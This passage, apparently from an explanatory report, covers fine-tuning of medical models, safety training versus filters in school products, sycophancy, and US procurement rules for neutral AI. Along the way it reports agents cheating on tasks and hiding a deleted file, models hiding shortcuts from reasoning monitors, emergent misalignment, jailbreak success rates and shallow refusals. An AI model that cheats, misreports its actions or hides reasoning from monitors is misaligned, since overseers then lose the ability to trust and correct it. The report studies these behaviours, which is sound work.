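new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. B could have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 131,072 trained numbers, or about 0.8% as many. Training so few numbers takes fewer computing resources, and removing BA restores the original model. But while BA is in place, the model uses the combined weights for every request, whatever the subject.

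For a narrow task, local examples can matter more than medical knowledge. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a test in which models sorted patients' messages to an online hospital by what the patients wanted. A model with 0.1 billion weights, fine-tuned on the hospital's data, did better than both a general model with 7 billion weights and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, since the other two models had not trained on that data. The result still shows why it is misleading to think of fine-tuning as schooling, because HuatuoGPT-II had far more medical knowledge but the task was to apply one hospital's categories.

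New facts are harder to teach through fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues checked which short factual questions Google's PaLM 2 could already answer, then fine-tuned it on mixtures with different shares of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly, and as it learned them it made more mistakes on other questions, including some about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

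One likely explanation is that these examples reward the model for stating things it has no basis for, and it then does the same on other questions. The size of the effect may be different in newer models than in PaLM 2, and in clinical work than on short trivia questions. But the result should worry anyone who plans to teach a model a new drug list by fine-tuning.

Retrieval suits a drug list better than fine-tuning does, because a correction takes effect as soon as someone updates the database, and a doctor can open the page to check the answer. It can still fail if the search finds the wrong page or the page is wrong, and WHO points out that a model with web access can pick up false material published after its training ended. Retrieval also can't teach a model a skill, such as recognising retinal disease in a photograph.

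Teaching is partly a skill of this kind. A good tutor gives a hint before an answer and notices which step a pupil has misunderstood, and a model can learn to do both from examples. Google reported in *LearnLM* (2024) that expert raters preferred its teaching model to the Gemini 1.5 Pro model it came from, by an average of 13%. This is a moderate gain in experts' ratings of the tutoring, and does not show that pupils learned more. A school that changes its exam syllabus should still give the model the new one as a document.

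### Medical models and their starting points

The clearest way to find out what medical training adds is to compare a medical model with the exact model it was built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for ten language models and two that also handle images. Most of the medical versions had been given further next-token training on medical text, mainly research articles, and some had also been trained on exam questions or conversations.

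The researchers counted a medical model as better or worse only when the difference was too large to put down to chance. Each figure in the table is a share of all model-test pairs.

| Type of question | How the models were prepared | Medical model better | No clear difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples in the prompt | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples in the prompt | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
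| Medical knowledge | Both models fine-tuned on the test's practice questions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Patients' notes | No examples in the prompt | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Patients' notes | Three examples in the prompt | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Patients' notes | Both models fine-tuned on the test's practice questions | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

Medical training mostly did not help, and it often made models perform worse when they worked from a prompt. It did help models that were then fine-tuned on medical knowledge questions, but only by 1.6 percentage points on average. That gain almost disappeared on patients' notes, which are closer to hospital work.

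Some of the losses had little to do with medical knowledge. When Jeong and colleagues forced each model to choose one of the answer letters, the medical models' loss rate on knowledge questions asked without examples fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. One medical model had often refused to answer questions about patients' notes or produced irrelevant text. Its training had apparently damaged its ability to answer in the expected form.

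Developers of medical models had reported much better results, and Jeong and colleagues show how the choice of prompt can produce them. Models are sensitive to prompt layout, so the researchers chose the best layout for each model separately. For one pair of models, the best layouts differed mainly in whether asterisks or hash marks surrounded the word "Question". When the researchers instead gave both models the layout that worked best for the medical model, and ignored the role of chance, the medical models' win rate on knowledge questions rose from 9.0% to 74.2% for prompts that contained no examples. A hospital reading a supplier's comparison should ask who chose the prompt.

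These models are now old, but *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tested how well newer ones assess research papers, still found few gains from specialisation, and only one pair of models differed significantly. Results from 2026 are more favourable to specialisation. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and compared them by win rate, roughly how often a model beats the others. On tasks with checkable answers, Google's MedGemma had a higher win rate than Gemma 3, the general model it came from, at both sizes tested. The rate rose from 0.321 to 0.378 for the first version of the small model and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the large one.

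Results for the other medical models are less clear. Warner and colleagues describe a gain of 0.035 for AntAngelMed over its starting model, but a table in their paper shows a difference of only 0.002. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below the general Qwen3 model it came from on checkable tasks (0.598 against 0.603) but clearly above it on open-ended ones (0.568 against 0.516). Language models marked the open-ended answers, so part of that gain could come from a style that those models score highly.

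The strongest evidence for medical fine-tuning comes from images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's own tests of MedGemma. On photographs of the retina, the large version's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 75.3% after fine-tuning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model, scored 27.7%. On tissue samples, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 71.6%. The retina photographs came from a collection that Google had partly used for training, which makes the task easier. But scores also rose on chest X-rays from a source not used in training. The small version went from 32.6 to 48.1 on a measure that balances missed findings against false alarms.

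MedGemma could learn something new from these images because general models have been trained on comparatively few labelled images of retinas. The web contains so many medical articles that further training on articles would repeat much of what a general model has already been trained on. Google also trained MedGemma's image component on millions of medical images paired with text, far more than most hospitals could assemble.

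The small MedGemma improved on text too. Its score on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam rose from 52.4% to 64.1%. Three doctors rated each answer to open-ended medical questions, and the share rated inaccurate fell from 18.5% to 15.4%, a worthwhile improvement that still left nearly one answer in six inaccurate.

### Specialist tools and the largest general models

A model fine-tuned for medicine can be better than the model it started from and still be worse than a bigger general model. In January 2024 WHO gave Google's Med-PaLM 2 as an example of a general model that a company was adapting for medicine. Two months earlier, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) had reported that GPT-4, with better prompts and no medical fine-tuning, beat Med-PaLM 2 on medical questions by a wide margin.

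Later comparisons mostly had similar results. *BRIDGE* (2025) tested 95 models on real clinical text. Medical models as a group did no better than general ones, and the best of them, MedGemma, came 14th. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models, and general models also led there, with GPT-5.2 scoring 39.2% and MedGemma 5.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, scored only slightly higher than MedGemma, at 6.4%, which suggests that medical training may still help a hospital that needs a small model on its own computers.

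These rankings don't show that medical training is useless, because the models also differ in size, age and much else. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* makes this point about its own results, in which most medical models also failed to beat several general ones. But the ranking may matter more to a hospital choosing a product than the reason for it, because a better general model would be more useful than a mediocre medical one.

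The argument has become heated over OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products that many doctors use. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, preprint, December 2025) first compared them with general models, and *Nature Medicine* published a version with newer models in June 2026. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of the exam questions correctly, against 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On realistic health conversations, the three general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, while both clinical tools scored below 63%.

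Those two tests are the weaker part of the study. The questions and answers may have been in the general models' training data, and a panel of three AI models marked the answers. In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version but said its main observation might be "directionally correct". *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the researchers responded by adding 100 questions based on real queries from doctors. Three doctors judged each answer without knowing which system had written it, and the general models again did better.

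OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and said the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing tool. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that he stood by the results and that the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

Soon afterwards, a different group, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in the doctors' own specialties, again without knowing which tool wrote each answer. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won roughly as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points.

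The study's questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and paid the doctors. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts. OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller among the others but didn't disappear. Its lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points on a set of questions from elsewhere. GPT-5.5 was also at a disadvantage because its answers were usually shorter, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

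Feng and colleagues also had the general models judge the same pairs. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its overall rankings were slightly negatively correlated with the doctors'. This is a good reason to give more weight to the 100 questions that doctors marked in the *Nature Medicine* study than to the conversations that AI models marked.

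Neither study measures fine-tuning. OpenEvidence is a whole product, and Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to "targeted engineering and customization". That could include its sources, its prompts and the way it presents answers, as well as its weights. Its biggest advantage, 38.8 points, was in the quality of its sources. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a research centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on tricky cases. That division seems sensible, although nobody has shown that either kind of tool improves patients' health.

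### Changes outside the specialism

A model can lose old abilities while it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model fine-tuned on discharge letters may get worse at arithmetic because the letters contain little of it. Developers can limit the loss by mixing general examples into the specialist ones or by training lightly. Sellergren and colleagues report that MedGemma kept Gemma 3's general abilities, so forgetting can be avoided.

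It is also easy to miss, because a test of the new skill won't reveal it. Warner and colleagues found that medically fine-tuned models were more likely to ignore formatting instructions, so their marking program at first counted some correct answers as wrong. A person could still understand such an answer, but hospital software that needs the dose in a particular field might fail to read it.

Fine-tuning can also have side effects that involve a model's values more than its skills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a small set of selected open-ended questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were malicious or alarming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

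The insecure code alone doesn't explain the change, because the same kind of training did not make the model broadly malicious when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model seems to have learned something general from examples of an assistant quietly harming the person it was helping. A hospital's letters contain no such examples, and the experiment gives no reason to expect a model trained to write them to become hostile. But it does show that a developer can't predict the effects of fine-tuning from the subject of the examples.

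A more ordinary risk is that fine-tuning on harmless material weakens a model's safety training, as happened in the earlier experiments cited by Latif and colleagues. A model fine-tuned on discharge letters, for example, gets thousands of examples of complying with a request and none of refusing one. A hospital could add examples of refusals, but it would have to know that they were needed.

### A hospital trains a model on its letters

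Suppose a hospital writes 4,000 discharge letters a year and fine-tunes an open model on the last five years of them. Each of the 20,000 examples pairs the notes from a patient's stay with the letter a doctor wrote. The new model soon writes letters that look like the hospital's own, and the doctors who try it are impressed.

In 3,000 of the examples, the doctor had added something that was not in the notes, such as a phone call with the patient's daughter. The doctor was right to include it, but the examples contain only the notes and the letter, so they train the model to add plausible details that have no source. The hospital would have to remove these letters or add the missing information to the notes.

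The hospital also changed its advice on restarting blood thinners six months ago. About 18,000 of the letters are older than that, so if the advice appears at a steady rate, the model was trained on the old version nine times as often as the new one. Adding the current protocol to the prompt would help, but the model might still use the old wording. These problems need different tests.

| What to retest | What fine-tuning may have changed |
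|---|---|
| Drugs, doses, allergies and events, checked against the notes | The model may invent the kind of detail that doctors used to add from memory |
| Any advice the hospital has changed | Old letters outnumber new ones |
| Instructions such as "leave this blank if the notes don't say" | The model may follow the usual pattern of a letter instead |
| The same notes with the patient's sex, race or income changed | The model may have learned past doctors' habits towards some patients |
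| Names and details from the training letters | The model may repeat one patient's information in another's letter |
| Questions about other subjects, and harmful requests | Old abilities and refusals may have weakened |
| The full product, with its system prompt, retrieval and filters | The model may respond differently to the same prompt or document |

The hospital should run the original model on the same cases so it can tell which faults came from its own fine-tuning. It also needs more cases than it might expect. If doctors check 300 letters and find no dangerous errors, the true rate could still be 1%, because a model with that rate would make no dangerous errors in 300 letters about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). At 4,000 letters a year, a 1% rate would mean about 40 dangerous letters.

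A hospital that fine-tunes a model can't assume that the developer's safety results still hold, because the developer tested the model before the hospital changed its weights. The results are still a useful starting point, and the hospital can rerun the same tests if the developer has published them. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, it may also lack the filters that the developer uses in its chatbot.

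The US Food and Drug Administration already takes a similar approach to medical devices. It can authorise planned changes to an AI device, such as retraining, in advance if the manufacturer explains how it will test them. A tool that only drafts letters may not count as a device. The hospital would then have to set its own rules, subject to any legal duties that come with modifying a model.

Before fine-tuning, the hospital could give the original model a template, three good example letters and the current protocol in the prompt. If doctors found the model's letters nearly as good, the hospital could keep the weights that the developer tested and change the blood-thinner advice by editing the protocol in the prompt.

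## Does safety training make a model safe for pupils and patients?

Few schools or clinics will fine-tune a model. Most buy a finished product or let people use a public chatbot, and they rely on its developer to have made it safe. Developers do this largely through safety training, but that only makes refusals more likely, and the model may refuse less often depending on the wording of the request, the language and the length of the conversation. A filter is separate from the model, so a supplier can test it on its own and replace it.

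People in the industry often call both of these "guardrails", so a school can't tell from the word which one it is buying. When something goes wrong, a supplier can add a missing phrase to a filter the same day, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, and retraining may change other answers too.

### What England asks of classroom AI

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets safety standards for AI products in English schools and colleges, mainly for the companies that sell them. Products must reliably keep pupils away from harmful content, alert staff when a pupil looks for it, and resist "jailbreaking" (getting round a system's safety measures). They must also detect signs of distress, give hints before full answers and limit how long a pupil can use them.

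The department never mentions safety training or trained refusals. It mentions training only in rules about using pupils' data and work to train models, and in a line about child-safety training for the staff who build the products. It mainly uses the word "filtering", for anything that stops harmful content from reaching a pupil. A teacher would probably picture a barrier between the pupil and an unchanged model, much like the one "prompt rejection" suggests to English judges.

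The previous edition, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2025), was clearer about this. It let suppliers either build filtering into a product or use extra filters that "work on top of an AI product". According to govdiff (2026), which tracks changes to government pages, the department renamed its "expectations" as "standards" in January 2026 and attributed the update to changes in the Online Safety Act and new risks from generative AI. Suppliers must now build the filtering in and sell a complete system, and the standards mention "a separate safety layer" only in passing, in the section on design and testing. This is sensible for schools, since few head teachers could choose and maintain a filter themselves, but it makes it harder to distinguish the filter from the model.

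The omission does less harm than the ones in the court guidance, because the department specifies results and leaves the means to the supplier. Some of those results are well chosen. Filtering has to keep working throughout a conversation, in several languages and despite misspellings, and trained refusals tend to weaken under these conditions. Suppliers also have to test each new version or model before release. A supplier that thought safety training was permanent might skip that test after switching to a newer model.

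Other requirements depend on how the model behaves. The table sorts some of them by the part of the product that would probably contribute most to meeting them.

| What the department requires | What would mostly do the work | Could a supplier add it to any model? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking prohibited content in several languages | A filter, backed up by trained refusals | Largely |
| Alerting the school's safeguarding lead | Monitoring software | Yes |
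| Ending a session at a time limit | Ordinary software | Yes |
| Avoiding phrases such as "I think" | The system prompt | Largely |
| Giving a hint before the answer | The system prompt and fine-tuning | Partly |
| Avoiding flattery and unjustified confidence | Post-training | Only partly |

Developers distinguish training from other safety measures in their own documents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for training the model, safeguards during use, and monitoring after launch. A school could reasonably ask its supplier for the same breakdown.

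The department also has a Head of AI Alignment for Education, Fay Skevington. According to the Bennett School's *Fay Skevington*, a biography on a University of Cambridge website, she published the standards, which cover design choices, "system behaviour" and social development as well as harmful content. "Alignment" in her job title therefore seems to cover the whole product, including its time limits, and not just what developers do to a model. The department is still working out what this means for real products. With its help, the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined examples of products that illustrate the standards.

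### Age limits and bans

An age limit doesn't depend on any theory of how training works. UN News' *UNESCO calls for regulations on AI use in schools* reports that UNESCO's 2023 guidance suggests considering a limit of 13 for classroom use. In a passage quoted by Euronews (2023), UNESCO asks countries to debate the right age for "independent conversations with GenAI platforms". Independence matters because a twelve-year-old using a chatbot alone has no teacher beside her to notice a bad answer. An age limit is still crude, because a model's refusals don't become reliable when a child turns 13, and a child can often get past the limit by typing a false date of birth.

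The two largest US school districts went further in September 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, reports that New York City banned AI tools for pupils up to eighth grade, when most are 13 or 14, and allowed high schools a limited set of approved tools. Later that day, Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 pupils. New York's ban affects nearly 600,000, or two-thirds of its pupils, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

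Both districts had blocked ChatGPT soon after its release and softened their position within months. In March 2026, New York proposed a traffic-light system that put almost all pupil use under a yellow light, leaving the decision to individual teachers. After a backlash, Chancellor Kamar Samuels admitted the draft "missed the mark".

A ban doesn't require distinguishing trained behaviour from filters, but the distinction matters for New York's approved high school tools because someone has to decide what makes a tool safe enough to approve. Mills Rodrigo reports that a coalition of teachers, pupils and parents welcomed the policy but objected that it had no metrics for evaluating tools.

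### How deep a refusal goes

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that refusals in the open models they studied depended mostly on the first few words of the answer. They compared aligned models with their base versions, token by token, on answers to harmful requests, and found that the two differed sharply at the start of an answer and much less after that. When they supplied the opening words of a refusal, even base models usually went on to refuse.

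That result suggests why the training was shallow. Once an answer begins with "I can't help with that", almost any model will continue refusing. A developer can therefore get refusals by making that opening more probable, and the training does little to the rest of the answer. If the answer begins some other way, the model's pretraining has much more influence over what follows.

As a possible remedy, Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that started out harmful and then turned into refusals, which made its safeguards harder to get round. Developers have since gone further. In 2024, for example, OpenAI began training its reasoning models to work through the company's written safety rules before answering.

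Recent tests suggest that the best models' safeguards have become much harder to get round. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the security company Gray Swan, includes a November 2026 contest in which people tried to get round the safeguards of 24 models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.1 Terra and a 91% chance against Nemotron. Real attempts aren't independent, and few pupils have the contestants' skill, but a determined pupil has time to make many attempts.

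Long conversations, which a pupil in distress may well have, can weaken safeguards even when the user isn't trying to get round them. In August 2025, when the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company published *Helping people when they need it most*. It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were most reliable in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, the model might suggest a crisis line when a user first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

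Anthropic has measured how much filters add to a model's safety training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-written attempts to get round Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards. The model's own training stopped 14%, and training and filters together stopped more than 95%. The filters increased refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, though they used about 24% more computing power. Anthropic designed them mainly to block help with dangerous weapons. A school can't assume that a filter would work as well for bullying or eating disorders, where it is harder to tell a harmful message from a helpful one.

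### One school, 20,000 exchanges

Suppose 99.5% of a chatbot's exchanges with pupils are suitable. If 1,000 pupils each have 20 exchanges in a week, about 100 of the 20,000 exchanges will be unsuitable. If these were spread at random, about 95 pupils would have at least one (1 − 0.995^20 is 9.5%). They would more likely cluster among pupils who have long conversations about painful subjects, or who write in a language the model handles badly. Fewer pupils would then be affected, but some would have several unsuitable ones.

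Adding a filter that catches 90% of the unsuitable exchanges and wrongly blocks 1% of the suitable ones would reduce the number of unsuitable exchanges that get through to ten. But the filter would also block 199 of the 19,900 suitable exchanges, perhaps including a homework question about the Holocaust or a private question about contraception. If every block sends an alert to the safeguarding lead, she will get 289 alerts in a week, 199 of them false alarms, and may soon stop reading them carefully.

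The supplier also has to measure the filter's 90% catch rate on the harmful exchanges that the model's training failed to prevent. A filter that catches 90% of obviously harmful messages may do much worse on the ones the model missed, since the same slang or unfamiliar language can cause both the model and the filter to fail. If the filter caught only half of those 100 exchanges, 50 would get through.

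### The disappearing disclaimer

Patients who ask a public chatbot about their health have no safeguarding lead, though some older models at least warned them that they were not talking to a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked a series of models 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted the answers that contained such a disclaimer. The rate fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

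These years are when the models were released, and the researchers tested all of them in early 2025. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and was raised a lot by questions about mental health, where 80.7% of its answers had a disclaimer. Only 0.3% of its answers had one when the question was about drug safety and interactions, such as whether two medicines were safe together. The researchers also didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, though many patients would find it more useful than a statement that the model isn't a doctor.

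Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't fit their other results. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, they report rates of 26.9% on mammograms, 68.8% on chest X-rays and 26.0% on skin photographs. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%. The decline is clearer at OpenAI, where successive versions of GPT-4o added a disclaimer to 11.7% of mammogram answers in May 2024, 1.7% in August and none in November.

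Nobody outside the companies knows why disclaimers became rarer. Models that read the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, so developers may have decided that better models didn't need them. Raters may also have preferred answers without disclaimers, in which case preference training would have made them rarer even if nobody had decided to remove them.

Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. A supplier that wants one every time would do better to have its software print the notice than to rely on the model to write it. The researchers tested the models directly, so they would have missed any notice that a company's website adds around the chat. But people stop reading a fixed notice that appears under every answer.

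### Answers that please

The origin of sycophancy is better documented. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an Anthropic-led study, analysed the kind of human comparisons that developers use in preference training. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one.

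Chen, Gao and colleagues tested the medical risk in *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025). They asked five models to write messages based on a false premise, such as that people should take acetaminophen instead of Tylenol because Tylenol had new side effects. The two are the same drug, and the models could match such names when asked. The GPT models still complied every time, and the most resistant Llama model complied in 42% of cases. The models did much better when the prompt allowed them to refuse and told them to recall the relevant facts first. Fine-tuning two models on examples of such requests also made them reject nearly all new ones, with little effect on their general abilities.

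The models in that experiment are now old, but the experiment still shows why training a model to refuse dangerous requests isn't enough. A request for a note about painkillers doesn't look dangerous, and a filter that checks for banned subjects would probably let it through too.

The Department for Education bans "sycophancy and flattery" in school products and gives the example "That's a brilliant idea - you should do it!" A filter could catch that sentence, but it couldn't easily catch a chatbot telling a pupil that her wrong answer about fractions is right, because the filter would have to work out the right answer itself. A supplier could test for this with matched pairs, giving the chatbot the same wrong answer once from a pupil who sounds sure and once from a pupil who doesn't. The supplier would need to repeat the test after every change of model, since an update can make sycophancy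 worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. The problem persists in newer models such as Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released in November 2026, which Gray Swan gives a score of 17.0% for sycophancy.

### What "safety-trained" covers

A supplier could truthfully call models safety-trained even if they behaved very differently. Gray Swan tested how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks when working as agents, carrying out a series of steps on a computer. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up shared storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

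The developer's name is not a reliable guide either. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, which a company selling to schools might well choose to keep its prices down. Gray Swan didn't test tutoring or medical advice, so these figures don't measure the chance of a bad answer to a pupil. But they are a good reason to ask which model a product uses and how that version performed on tests relevant to a school.

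Training can also make a fault harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes Google's safety work on a new model, which included a study of an earlier, small training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full report. Language about shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggested shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

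If those features measure shortcuts fairly, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. The run with the penalty was not part of any model that Google released, but it shows how a developer could report a large drop in visible misbehaviour while total misbehaviour increased, much as training against openly racist answers can leave bias against a dialect in place.

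### When the training fails

A school can use a chatbot safely even if it sometimes answers requests it should refuse, provided the school doesn't rely on refusals alone. The Department for Education asks for filters, alerts, time limits that pupils can't bypass, and reports that staff can read. If an unsuitable exchange gets past the filter, monitoring may flag it the same day, and a teacher who knows the pupil can talk to her. An age limit reduces the number of young children who depend on these protections. Each layer will sometimes fail, but a pupil is harmed only when all of them fail on the same exchange and nobody notices in time.

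These layers also have drawbacks. To detect distress, a product has to monitor disclosures about feelings, unusual use at night and phrases such as "no one will help". The department asks suppliers to store as little of this data as possible, but a pupil who knows that the school's chatbot reports to staff may take her problems to one that doesn't.

A hospital can use the same approach for a tool on its own wards, with a clinician checking the answers. A patient using a public chatbot at home usually has only the protection that the developer built in. The same is true of a Los Angeles pupil using her own phone, because the moratorium covers district devices. In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers some of these chatbots, including those that search live websites, and requires their providers to protect children from content such as instructions for self-harm. It gives much less protection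 to an adult who asks whether two medicines are safe together and gets a confident wrong answer.

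## Can a government buy a truthful and neutral model?

Unlike a patient who gets a confident wrong answer from a public chatbot, a government agency has a contract it can enforce. Since 2025, the US government has tried to use its contracts to get models that tell the truth and don't take sides. On 23 July 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which allows agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

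The truth-seeking principle requires a model to be truthful when users want facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily see them.

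The neutrality principle combines a rule about behaviour with a rule about intent. If a model leaned left only because its raters liked left-leaning answers, it would break the behaviour rule without breaking the intent rule, because its developer would not have intended the bias. The intent rule is also fairly easy to satisfy, because Trump told officials to let vendors meet it by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results.

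The order names only one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which Trump defined to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, called DEI the main target. One of the order's three examples of bias is the Gemini image episode.

### What agencies must ask vendors

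In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum known as M-26-04. The memorandum restates the order's neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

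Every vendor of an LLM must supply four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
- resources that help people use the model properly
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles, for which a general inbox will do.

A large developer will already have most of these. An agency may learn very little about slant from them, since a model card can describe preference training in a sentence without mentioning who rated the answers or what instructions the raters followed.

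Agencies that want more information can ask for it, and OMB's list of what to request describes LLMs better than most of the guidance for judges, doctors and teachers does. The list has separate entries for training, system prompts, filters, test results, the controls a customer can adjust, and changes made by a reseller. An agency that works through it will learn that a model's behaviour can have several sources, and that the company selling the product may have altered what the developer built. One flaw is that OMB puts system prompts and filters under the heading "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although neither changes a model's weights.

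The Department of Energy seems to have misunderstood that heading in its own rules, which it issued eight weeks after the deadline. Its acquisition letter for contracting officers, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), paraphrases OMB's heading as activities "before and after training", but post-training is part of training. In the attached contract clause, a paragraph headed "Pre- and post-training information" lists system prompts and safety policies, attempts to break the model before release, and monitoring afterwards, none of which is a training step.

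| Where a slant could enter | What OMB suggests asking | What the Energy clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Actions that affect factual accuracy; any training done abroad | Data characteristics "where reasonably knowable" |
| The developer's preference training | Actions that affect factual accuracy | No specific item |
| System prompt | Guidelines for answering, especially on disputed matters | Prompts that materially affect behaviour |
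| Filter | The types of output it restricts | Safety policies, and notice of important changes |
| A reseller's changes | Filters, prompts and fine-tuning | Modifications, fine-tuning and extra training |

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model must therefore explain how it expects the fine-tuning to affect bias, but the original developer can sell its own model without describing how raters chose between answers.

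The Energy clause has stronger requirements for results, so it catches unintended slant that the order's rule on intent would miss. Contractors must ensure that a model's default answers don't promote or disadvantage "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". They must test for slant, using pairs of matched prompts where feasible, and recheck the model every year. If a contractor fails to fix a fault, the department can withhold payment, suspend the tool or end the contract.

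The clause doesn't cover management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The department says deciding which research models the policy should cover is too complex, and it promises further guidance.

### Why a truthful model still guesses

A contract for truthfulness is hard to fulfil because of how developers train and score models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues, explains the problem using facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous. The paper argues that if a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, but has too little evidence to tell the right date from a plausible one.

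Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer. Most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better than admitting ignorance. Developers who choose training methods that raise these scores will end up with a model that guesses.

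Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold, t, and charging t / (1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

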